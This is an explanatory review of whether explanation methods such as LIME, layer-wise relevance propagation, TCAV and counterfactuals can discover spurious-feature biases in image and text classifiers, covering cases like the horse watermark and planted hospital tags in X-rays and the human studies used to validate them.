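# Automated discovery of bias by explanation methods, and its validation against human judgement

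## What it means to discover a bias automatically

A machine-learning classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs or texts, into categories. Developers train it on examples that people have already labelled, and training favours any feature that predicts the labels. If most photographs of one animal share a background, the background may predict the label about as well as the animal does, and the trained classifier may rely on it. Such a background is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the data but has no meaningful connection to the task. A model has a bias if it systematically relies on a feature it should not use.

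Accuracy tests often fail to expose a bias of this kind, because developers usually measure accuracy on held-back examples from the same collection, where the same coincidence holds. Another way to look for such a bias is to use an explanation method, which is any procedure that reports what a model's output depends on, whether as a picture, a ranking, a set of examples or a sentence. Whether such a method can find a bias that nobody had suspected, and how much of the work people still do, depends on what counts as discovery. Two early examples, one about wolves and one about horses, help clarify what the word means.

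### Wolves, huskies and snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and fitted a simple statistical model to features from an early layer of Google's Inception image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose. This is a planted bias, meaning that the experimenters put it there and so already know what the classifier relies on.

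The explanations came from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which the same paper introduced. LIME needs no access to the inside of a model. It divides a photograph into contiguous patches of similar pixels, makes many altered copies in which it greys out a random selection of patches, and runs the classifier on every copy. It then looks for a simple weighted sum of patches, g, that imitates the classifier, f, as closely as possible, by minimising

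Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

over all the copies. Here z is an altered copy, z′ is the record of which patches are still visible in it, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. Because of that weight, the result describes how the classifier behaves near this one photograph and may not hold elsewhere. A cap on the number of patches in the sum keeps the explanation short enough to read. The user sees the patches that pushed the answer towards "wolf", with the rest of the picture in grey. The choice of patches also limits what LIME can reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro": the tone belongs to the whole picture, so no selection of patches can express it.

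Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". The students wrote down whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same ten pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators independently read the answers, and a majority decided whether each student had mentioned snow or the background. The number of students who mentioned either rose from 12 before the explanations to 25 after, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

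That large change is weak evidence of discovery. The researchers already knew about the snow, and nearly half the students had thought of it from the predictions alone, where both mistakes suggested it. No separate group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so the counts don't separate the effect of LIME from the effect of looking again and being asked the same question twice.

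A less famous example in the same paper comes closer to a real discovery, because nobody had planted the bias. A text classifier separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, in a standard collection of newsgroup posts, with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME's explanations gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy fell to 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. Ribeiro and colleagues say that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers with the same defect.

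### A watermark on photographs of horses

The horse classifier also acquired its bias by accident. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark with 20 object categories. One used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises local patterns across an image, and the other was a deep neural network. They scored almost the same on horses, with 80.45% and 81.60% average precision, so the scores gave no reason to suspect a bias.

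The researchers then applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It works backwards from the model's output score, layer by layer, dividing the score among the units that contributed to it until every pixel has a share. These shares can be drawn as a heatmap. For a horse photograph, the neural network's heatmap lay over the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay almost entirely over the bottom left corner, where a careful look revealed a copyright tag.

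Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* that about a fifth of the benchmark's horse pictures carried the tag. Removing the tag weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision significantly but left the neural network's virtually unchanged. Pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

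Reading heatmaps one by one is slow, so the same paper introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a procedure for sorting them. It computes a heatmap for every picture in a category, shrinks the heatmaps to a common coarse size, links each to its nearest neighbours, and searches the resulting network for groups with many links inside and few to the outside. For horses it produced four groups. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one group, hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and a watermark in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. A person then looked at the groups and recognised what the heatmaps in each had in common. The appendix to the preprint of *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019) reports that the same procedure showed only one dense cluster when applied to the photographs themselves instead of the heatmaps.

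The aeroplane images are a better example than the horse images of software revealing an unsuspected bias, because people had found the horse watermark by eye years before the clustering. The neural network accepts only square images, so software pads the edges of the others, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers had inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories and missed the network's reliance on this padding. SpRAy separated the aeroplane heatmaps into sharply distinct groups. In one group, the network relied on the padding, and changing how the software padded the images strongly affected the network's output.

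More recent work has weakened the case for inferring a bias from heatmaps alone. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions: a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, on half of each, or on no training pictures. Networks trained in the first condition learned to use the watermark, and their AUROC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the animal. Yet five explanation methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three conditions. The presence of a watermark in the test picture accounted for 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, while whether the watermark had been informative or merely common in training accounted for 2% to 3%. An edge-detection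 filter, which uses no model, also highlighted the watermark.

A bright patch over a watermark can therefore indicate a bias the model does not have. The horse result still holds because it rests on cutting and pasting the tag. It is also hard to explain by visual prominence alone, since the neural network's heatmaps did not highlight the same tag in the same photographs. That comparison is not quite like for like, though, because the researchers used different variants of LRP for the two models.

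### Five steps

Discovering a bias in these cases involved at least five tasks. The first is to propose candidate features, which determine what biases can be found. The second is to notice that one of these features recurs across many inputs. The third is to name the pattern, for example by identifying heat in the bottom left corner as a copyright tag. Fourth, somebody has to judge that the model should not use the feature, and fifth, an experiment has to confirm that the model relies on it.

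| Step | Wolves and snow | Horse watermark | Aeroplane padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing candidate features | Software (patches) | Software (pixels) | Software (pixels) |
| Noticing a pattern | Students, over ten explained pictures | Researchers reading heatmaps; clustering later | Clustering |
| Naming it | Students | Researchers | Researchers |
| Judging it undesirable | Researchers, in advance | Researchers | Researchers |
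| Confirming reliance | Researchers, by building the bias in and testing 60 more pictures | Researchers, by removing and pasting the tag | Researchers, by changing the padding |

A claim to work "without human intervention" can refer to any row of this table. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that SpRAy summarises a classifier's strategies "without any human interaction", but called the method semi-automated in the same paper. Both descriptions are fair because software did the grouping and people did the rest. *UNMASK* (2026), a recent system for text classifiers, automates other steps. A language model proposes candidate shortcuts as small yes-or-no tests that a computer can run on every text, and the system then checks causally whether the classifier exploits them, with no human annotation. Each candidate is named at the start because it is first written as a hypothesis. The developers also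 do part of the judging in advance when they decide to ask for surface patterns.

Judging whether a feature is a bias is the hardest step to automate. A classifier that recognises horses by the fences they jump over will do well at a riding tournament and badly in a field, and a heatmap can't be used to decide which setting matters. Clark and colleagues argue more generally that explanation methods can at best screen for features associated with the label, and that experts in the subject must decide which of those are legitimate. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, likewise hold that calling a signal spurious ultimately takes domain expertise.

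### Unfair outcomes and unknown biases

Bias, in the sense of reliance on the wrong feature, differs from an unfair outcome, though one may cause the other. The horse watermark, for example, harmed no social group. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes fairness as the absence of discrimination against protected groups, and treats explanation as one way to check for it. Not every use of a protected attribute is unfair. A model that predicts reoffending might use race or sex only to subtract their influence from its other inputs, which Clark and colleagues note may be desirable both legally and ethically. An explanation that shows only that the model uses sex would not distinguish this kind of use from an unfair one.

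A bias is known if somebody can already state it, and therefore test for it directly, and unknown if nobody checking the model has thought of it. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention word embeddings, numerical representations of words learned from text, whose gender bias became apparent only after people had built them. As *Let Samples Speak* (2025) explains, methods for removing known biases commonly assume that the unwanted attribute is labelled, whereas methods for unknown biases have to assume something about what biases look like. Some, for instance, treat a model's errors as a stand-in for the examples that go against its bias. A method will miss a bias that breaks its assumption, as LIME misses the sepia tone.

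Whether a bias is known also depends on the observer. Ribeiro and his co-authors knew about the snow but their students did not, so a planted bias can imitate an unknown one in an experiment. The distinction matters in practice because Adebayo and colleagues found that explanations helped people little when nobody had told them what to look for.

### Kinds of explanation

LIME and LRP are feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input, such as each pixel, by its importance to the output. Concept-based explanations measure how much the output depends on the model's internal representation of properties that people recognise, such as stripes. Early versions needed a user to supply the concept, which is hard to do when the bias is unknown. Later versions extract concepts automatically, but a person then has to work out what they are.

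A counterfactual is a version of an input with one thing changed, used to see whether the output changes. The horse photograph without its tag is a counterfactual made by hand, and generative models can now produce counterfactuals in bulk. Example-based methods explain a prediction using other data, for instance by ranking the training examples that most influenced it. A language model can also write an explanation in words, about its own answer or about another model.

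An explanation can persuade people without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. In their example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people will produce explanations that sound right, but nothing ties them to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that when an explanation has legal consequences, plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination.

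Researchers can easily measure plausibility by asking people, but they have to use proxies for faithfulness because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these proxies rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions, so validation remains an open problem. One common proxy deletes the features that an explanation marks as important and records how far the model's performance drops. This test is poorly suited to finding spurious features because, according to Clark and colleagues, an explanation can also score well by highlighting features that have no link to the label and that the model uses only to cancel out noise.

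### Testing whether explanations help

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels. At the most demanding level, real users do the real task, as when doctors make diagnoses with and without an explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this the strongest evidence of success, but expensive, and they want the explanations compared with those that people produce for one another. The middle level uses simplified tasks that lay people can do, which are cheaper and allow larger samples. The lowest level involves no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy for quality, such as the number of features they mention. Earlier human experiments need to support the choice of proxy. The wolf study belongs to the middle level because its participants were students with some training and its classifier was one that nobody would deploy.

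What participants have to do matters as much as who they are. Asking them to choose the better of two explanations measures only plausibility. A stricter task gives them an input and an explanation and asks them to predict the model's output, or to say what change to the input would alter it. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, reviewed the common tasks before designing their own study. Predicting a neural network's output requires so much understanding that participants in earlier work had low accuracy. Trust ratings depend on many factors that are hard to control. When participants in their pilot studies were asked whether a model was fit for deployment, they approved models they knew to be biased. A small instance of the same problem appears in Ribeiro's study, where only two students failed to name the snow at the end but three still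 trusted the classifier, so at least one had seen the flaw and trusted it anyway.

Sixt and colleagues therefore prefer to ask participants about the bias itself. Participants mark each feature as relevant or irrelevant to the model, and the experimenters compare their answers with the truth. Sixt and colleagues also insist on a comparison with people who see only inputs and outputs, because in practice biases often come to light that way. Twitter's users, for example, found that its image-cropping algorithm favoured white people over people of colour. Scoring participants' answers requires ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the model relies on. Experimenters can arrange that by planting a bias, but nobody has a complete list of the biases in a model already in use, so nobody can count the ones a search has missed.

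## A hospital tag planted in X-rays

Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 experiments around a hypothetical engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. She does not know that the network relies on a tag that marks the images from one hospital. They wanted to find out whether an explanation method would reveal the problem to her. Demonstrations such as the wolves and the horses suggested that it would, but several user studies had found that people struggle to spot spurious features with explanations.

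### Planting the bias and checking that it took hold

The main experiments used hand X-rays from a public contest, sorted into five stages of development from infancy to post-puberty. The researchers trained on 12,282 images and kept 200 for testing. They repeated the experiments on knee X-rays, which show five grades of arthritis, and on photographs of ten dog breeds. They used a small six-layer network and ResNet-50, a larger standard image classifier.

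Adebayo and colleagues planted three features, each in separate networks: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blur over the background. To plant the tag, they pasted it onto only the pre-puberty hands in the training set, then trained a network on the altered images in the usual way. The tag now predicted the label, although it has no medical connection to the age of a hand. They class the tag and the stripes as visible features and the blur as non-visible.

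Training on altered images does not guarantee that a network will use the planted feature, so the researchers measured its reliance with a spurious score:

spurious score = P( f(x with the feature) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here f(x) is the label the network gives an image x without the feature, and j is the class that carried the feature in training. Suppose the network labels 40 of the 200 test X-rays "pre-puberty". The calculation excludes these 40, because adding the tag could not switch them to "pre-puberty". The researchers paste the tag onto the remaining 160. If 144 of them switch to "pre-puberty", the score is 144/160 = 0.90. If 8 switch, it is 0.05.

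A network counts as a spurious model if its score is above 0.85 for one of the planted features, and as a normal model if its score is below 0.1 for all three features and every class. The experiments leave out networks in between, so they cover only very strong biases. A normal model may still have some other bias that nobody planted.

The spurious score is a good test for bias and requires no explanation method, but only someone who already suspects the tag can use it.

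### Three comparisons

Each of the paper's three main measures is the similarity between two explanations.

| Measure | Explanation under test | Compared with | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | Spurious model, images with the feature | An ideal explanation that highlights only the feature | The method exposes the bias when the feature is in the image |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model, images without the feature | Normal model, images without the feature | The method is unlikely to alert a user to the bias |
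| False alarm | Normal model, images with the feature | Spurious model, images with the feature | The method may make a normal model look biased |

The cause-for-concern measure is closest to the engineer's situation, since she doesn't know about the tag and may inspect only images that lack it. A variant of the false-alarm measure compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one.

The researchers measured similarity between heatmaps with the structural similarity index, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

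The researchers tested four feature attribution methods. The plain gradient measures how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it calculates the gradient backward through the network. The figures for the hand X-rays are averages over networks trained from five random starting points.

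| Planted feature and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: normal model against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
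| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

In hand X-rays with the tag, all four methods highlighted it for the spurious models, and guided backpropagation came closest to the ideal heatmap. But the normal models' heatmaps also resembled the ideal, although those models ignore the tag. The gap in similarity to the ideal between spurious and normal models was only 0.09 for the plain gradient and at most 0.21. For dog photographs with the tag, the plain gradient matched the ideal better for normal models (0.76) than for spurious ones (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence of bias, and Clark and colleagues later found much the same for watermarks.

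The methods did far worse on the blur, even though adding it reliably changed the spurious models' answers. One likely reason is that a blur removes detail without adding an object. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) notes that attribution methods in general can miss a model's sensitivity to colour profile or rescaling, and can't highlight the absence of a feature. The result for the blur is less certain than the one for the tag, because another table in the 2022 paper's appendix gives similarities of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blurred hands, and its row labels seem to describe the same comparison with the ideal.

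### Concepts and training examples

The concept-based method was TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). A user collects pictures that show a concept, and a simple classifier learns which direction in the network's internal representation separates them from other pictures. TCAV then measures how sensitive the network's score for a class is to changes in that direction. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the regions that doctors inspect, such as the finger joints and the wrist, and the researchers added the planted features as further concepts.

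TCAV revealed the reliance on the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for those concepts, but not the reliance on the blur. It also did not falsely flag the normal models. With only the anatomical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of spurious and normal models. A difference may still exist, but this result would not alert an engineer who hasn't thought of the tag.

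Software can propose the concepts instead. A method called ACE cuts images into segments and groups similar segments into candidate concepts, so it can only propose features that the segmentation isolates. When Adebayo and colleagues tried the segmentation step, it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

The third kind of explanation ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. Influence functions estimate how much the error on a test image would change if training gave more weight to a particular training image. For test images with a planted feature, even the blur, more of the top-ranked training images shared that feature when the model was spurious. But a user would have to pick a test image that contains the feature and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common. A common quality check, the share of top-ranked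 images that belong to the test image's class, could also mislead her. That share rose in the spurious models, presumably because all the tagged training images came from one class.

### Two hundred participants

To test whether people could use the explanations, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants judged the dog-breed classifier, so the study does not show how well radiologists would do with X-rays. The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, that the model might rely on spurious features. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

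The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a result that the paper reports as statistically significant.

| Explanation | Untold: normal model | Untold: spurious model | Told: normal model | Told: spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 3* | 4* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3* | 3 | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3* | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who knew about the possible spurious features and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2. The researchers conclude that none of the methods worked for participants who had not been warned.

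That conclusion applies a strict standard. Participants who had not been told about the spurious signal gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with any of the explanations and 4 without one. Those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the normal model a median of 4, so they rated the spurious model lower than the normal one. Those who saw influential training images gave both models a median of 3. SmoothGrad and TCAV may therefore have made people warier of the spurious model without leading them to reject it.

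The deployment ratings are a poor test of whether those people had noticed the bias. Oddly, told participants who saw no explanation preferred the spurious model to the normal one.

### What a low cause-for-concern score means

Adebayo and colleagues' main conclusion about unknown biases is that the attribution methods do not indicate them, but the results for the tag clearly fit this conclusion for only one of the four methods. By the paper's definition, a high cause-for-concern score means that a method is unlikely to alert the user. Guided backpropagation scored 0.75 on the hands. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 across the hands, knees and dogs, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule of thumb. Their heatmaps differed considerably between spurious and normal models, so a user apparently had something to notice.

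A low score doesn't prove that a user could detect the bias either. Two networks that start from different random values can produce different heatmaps even if they learn from the same data and neither has the planted bias. The missing baseline is the similarity between two normal models, A and B, on the same untagged images:

baseline = S( E_A(x), E_B(x) )

E is the heatmap and S is the structural similarity index. If this baseline were 0.80, a score of 0.37 between a spurious and a normal model would suggest that the bias had changed the heatmaps. If the baseline were also 0.37, the score would reflect only ordinary variation between networks. The researchers trained five networks per condition, so they could have made the comparison, but the paper does not report it.

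An earlier study that Adebayo co-wrote suggests the likely answer. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, compared heatmaps from two separately trained networks of the same design, neither with a planted bias. On chest X-rays, the similarity of their SmoothGrad maps was 0.18 for collapsed lung and 0.27 for pneumonia. XRAI, which scores whole regions, reached 0.64 and 0.84. The images and networks differ from those in the 2022 paper, so the figures can't be subtracted directly, but SmoothGrad's 0.39 on the hand X-rays doesn't indicate an unusual difference. Ordinary variation between networks may therefore hide any effect of the tag, in which case the pessimistic conclusion is right for a reason that the 2022 paper doesn't give. The engineer's task is harder still, because she has no normal model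 to compare with hers.

### A classifier in place of the user

A reply from the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), made the missing comparison on a larger scale. The researchers trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models for each planted feature, then trained a classifier to predict from a single explanation which kind of model had produced it. The classifier learned from explanations from 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on explanations of new images from the other 30 of each kind. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score well above that can't come from the quirks of one pair of networks.

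The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

loss ≈ 1 − D(explanations from spurious models, explanations from normal models)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions that equals 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the classifiers were rarely good enough for this approximation to hold, so the researchers used accuracy instead. Accuracy also allows a comparison between heatmaps, concepts and training examples, for which the 2022 measures use different units.

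The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the planted features were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. On dSprites, a dataset of flat shapes, heatmaps from integrated gradients scored 0.72 to 0.83, influential training examples 0.80 to 0.89 and concepts 0.71 to 0.74. On 3dshapes, a dataset of three-dimensional scenes, heatmaps scored 0.99 to 1.00, while the other two methods ranged from 0.57 to 0.87. The 3dshapes heatmaps revealed the model's bias almost every time, even for images that lacked the planted feature and belonged to a class unrelated to it.

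Cardozo and colleagues also exposed a weakness in the 2022 measures by testing them on heatmaps of pure noise, which contain no information about any model. Known-signal detection was 0.97 and the other two measures were almost 1.00, while the Explainer Divergence Score was 0.51.

These results show that explanations contain traces of a bias, but not that the classifier can discover an unknown one. It was trained on explanations labelled "spurious" or "normal", and the spurious ones came from models with exactly the bias in question. Anyone who could assemble such a collection would already know about the bias. The classifier's output also doesn't identify the feature behind the bias.

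The traces may not concern the feature directly. In a test on dSprites, the researchers constructed ideal heatmaps that showed only what each model relied on. For images with neither the planted feature nor its class, the classifier scored 0.49 on these heatmaps, as expected, because both kinds of model rely on the shape in such images. It scored 0.59 to 0.69 on real heatmaps of such images, so it was using some other side effect of the altered training. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person would see no obvious sign of the bias in such heatmaps, though they did not test people.

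### False alarms under weaker and stronger biases

The 2022 experiments compare models that rely almost completely on a feature with models that barely respond to it. Two other studies varied the strength of the association in the training data, which is a better test of whether an explanation reflects the size of a bias.

In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained classifiers to diagnose an enlarged heart from chest X-rays. They added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a slanting dark area to 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive training images. The planted feature appeared in the same proportion in the test images, so the bias raised the classifier's measured performance, which was nearly perfect at 100%. The main measure was the share of the feature's pixels that fell within the 10% of pixels the explanation method ranked as most important. This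 share should be near zero for a model trained without the feature and rise as the model relies more on it.

SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to this pattern. SHAP hides parts of an image in different combinations and gives each part a share of the resulting change in output. Attri-Net is a classifier whose design makes its heatmaps part of the decision. SHAP did extremely well on the tag but poorly on the bright lines, probably because the small tag fits inside one of the patches into which SHAP divides the image. Guided backpropagation scored about the same whether or not the training data contained the feature. This fits the 2022 results, in which it was the best at highlighting the known tag and also the most prone to false alarms.

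The 0% condition may be an imperfect control, though. Sun and colleagues scored only images for which adding the feature changed the classifier's answer. If they applied that rule to the 0% models too, the feature did affect those answers, and highlighting it was correct. The measure also requires knowing where the feature is, so SHAP succeeded at highlighting a bias the researchers already knew about. They left tests with people to future work.

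The other study concerned a social bias. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained five classifiers to tell doctors from nurses. One was trained on pictures in which all the doctors were men and all the nurses were women, one on the reverse, one on a balanced set, and two on mixes in between. They examined 200 heatmaps per model from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind a decision. They counted a heatmap as a sign of gender bias if it highlighted the face, head, hair or gender-specific headwear.

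| Men among doctors : men among nurses | Accuracy gap between subgroups (percentage points) | Heatmaps suggesting bias | TCAV difference between male and female concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% : 0% | 19.4 | 19% | 44.0 |
| 75% : 25% | 3.7 | 20% | 37.5 |
| 50% : 50% | 2.0 | 16% | 6.5 |
| 25% : 75% | 9.2 | 18% | 32.5 |
| 0% : 100% | 25.9 | 19% | 34.5 |

The share of suspicious heatmaps barely changed as the accuracy gap grew from 2 to almost 26 points. Someone who saw only the balanced model's heatmaps would find signs of gender bias in about one in six, and could not tell that the most biased models produce hardly more. TCAV separated the balanced model from the others, but its score did not reliably indicate the size of the gap, because it was higher for a gap of 3.7 points than for one of 25.9.

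Some of these heatmaps may have been accurate, since a classifier can use a face without treating men and women very differently. If so, the mistake was reading a highlighted face as gender bias. Tong and Kagal found that checking the heatmaps took about as much work as labelling the pictures by gender, and those labels would have let them measure the accuracy gap directly.

### Newer methods

Since 2025, researchers have addressed some of these weaknesses separately. An ordinary heatmap can't highlight a tag that is missing from the test image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) draw the heatmap on training images instead. Their method scores how closely a training image's effect on the network matches that of the test image, then finds the pixels in the training image that the score is most sensitive to. It exposed a planted patch that conventional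 attribution missed. The user still has to recognise the patch as a problem, but no longer has to choose a test image that contains it.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the lack of a normal model for comparison. Its method, OSCAR, divides images into regions and ranks the regions by importance for three models: the one under test, one trained on data balanced for an attribute such as sex, and one trained to predict that attribute. It then measures how closely the rankings agree. If the model under test relies on the attribute, its ranking should be closer to the attribute predictor's than the balanced model's ranking is.

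These correlations were stable across repeated training runs on face photographs, chest X-rays and brain scans, and they varied with the strength of the association in the training data. They can also reveal a model's reliance on cues that people can't see. But OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute, so someone must suspect it first. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) also starts from known sensitive attributes.

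Clustering heatmaps, as SpRAy does, avoids that requirement. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used this approach to group images in datasets where very few examples went against the spurious association. The method struggled with complex features and with such rare groups. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) instead automated the identification of spurious concepts among a network's internal features, in an experiment on chest X-rays.

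## Two invented animals and a simple baseline

Sixt and colleagues asked 240 people which features a network used, whereas the hospital-tag study had collected deployment ratings. Some of the participants saw no explanation, only pictures sorted by the network's output.

### Peeky and Stretchy

The pictures come from Two4Two, a program that renders two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy. Each has eight blocks, with four in a row for the spine and two pairs for the legs. One pair of legs is always extended. The other slides along the spine, inwards for a Peeky and outwards for a Stretchy, and a number from 0 to 1 sets its position. Peekies have values up to 0.52 and Stretchies have values from 0.48, so between 0.48 and 0.52 the legs don't show which animal it is, which makes other cues useful to a network. Researchers can separately set the colour of the animal and of the background, the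 shape of the blocks (from cubes to spheres), and the animal's posture and place in the picture.

Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) explain in *Two4Two* why they invented animals instead of using photographs. Medical images mean little to lay people, and researchers often can't recruit experts. With everyday photographs, people have their own ideas about how a machine should recognise a horse, for example, and in one earlier study some participants began to reason about particular pieces of riding equipment. Objects pasted onto new backgrounds can look odd, so a dog in a bamboo forest makes people suspect the background. Nobody has prior knowledge of invented animals such as Peekies, and people can learn to recognise them in a few minutes.

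For the 2022 study, the researchers planted two biases in the training pictures, one in shape and one in colour. When the legs clearly identified the animal, Peekies were mostly cubic and Stretchies mostly round, but shape was random for leg positions between 0.45 and 0.55. Shape therefore predicted the animal but added no information beyond the leg position. Colour did add information, because when the legs were ambiguous, Peekies were more likely to be blue and Stretchies red. This pattern faded as the legs became clearer. Background and posture were random throughout.

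### Measuring what the network uses

Two4Two can redraw a picture with only one attribute changed, so Sixt and colleagues could directly measure how much each attribute influenced the trained network. They compared the network's logits, which are its raw output scores, for many pairs of original and redrawn pictures. In this network, the logit's sign gives the predicted animal and its size indicates how certain the network is.

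The researchers calculated how often the change flipped the prediction and how far it typically moved the logit. They also fitted a straight line that predicts the change in the logit from the change in the attribute, and reported how well it fits:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual change − predicted change)² / Σ(actual change − average change)²

An R² of 1 means the change in the attribute fully determines the change in the logit, and an R² of 0 means the line predicts nothing.

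| Attribute changed | Predictions flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.933 |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.751 |
| Blocks' shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.307 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.006 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.001 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.000 |

The researchers treated legs, colour and shape as relevant to the network, and background and posture as irrelevant. The classification is less clear-cut for posture than for background. Bending the animal flips almost as many predictions as changing the shape of its blocks, and moves the logit slightly more, but only the effect of shape has a consistent direction. A straight line would also miss an influence that depends on something else, such as a rotation that pushes blue animals towards "Peeky" and red ones towards "Stretchy". A participant could therefore reasonably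 call posture relevant, although that answer was wrong by the study's definition.

### Three ways to show the same network

All participants judged the same network, which was correct on 96.7% of test pictures. Each participant saw 50 pictures in ten rows of five, and only the content of the pictures differed between participants.

The baseline was a sorted grid of ordinary test pictures. Its five columns ran from "very certain" Peekies through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchies, and each covered a fifth of the logit values. Users could look down a column to see what its pictures had in common and along a row to see what changed.

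The second group saw counterfactuals. The network was invertible, which means that every picture x corresponds to a list of internal features z = φ(x), and the inverse function φ⁻¹ turns the features back into exactly that picture. The logit is a weighted sum of the features:

f(x) = w · z + b

To change the prediction, the researchers move the features along the weights and convert the result back into a picture:

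x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

A step of size α changes the logit by α(w · w), so if w · w is 4, a step of 0.5 raises the logit by 2. Each row showed one animal gradually turning from a Peeky into a Stretchy. The same network classifies and generates the images, so there is no separate image generator that could introduce extra changes.

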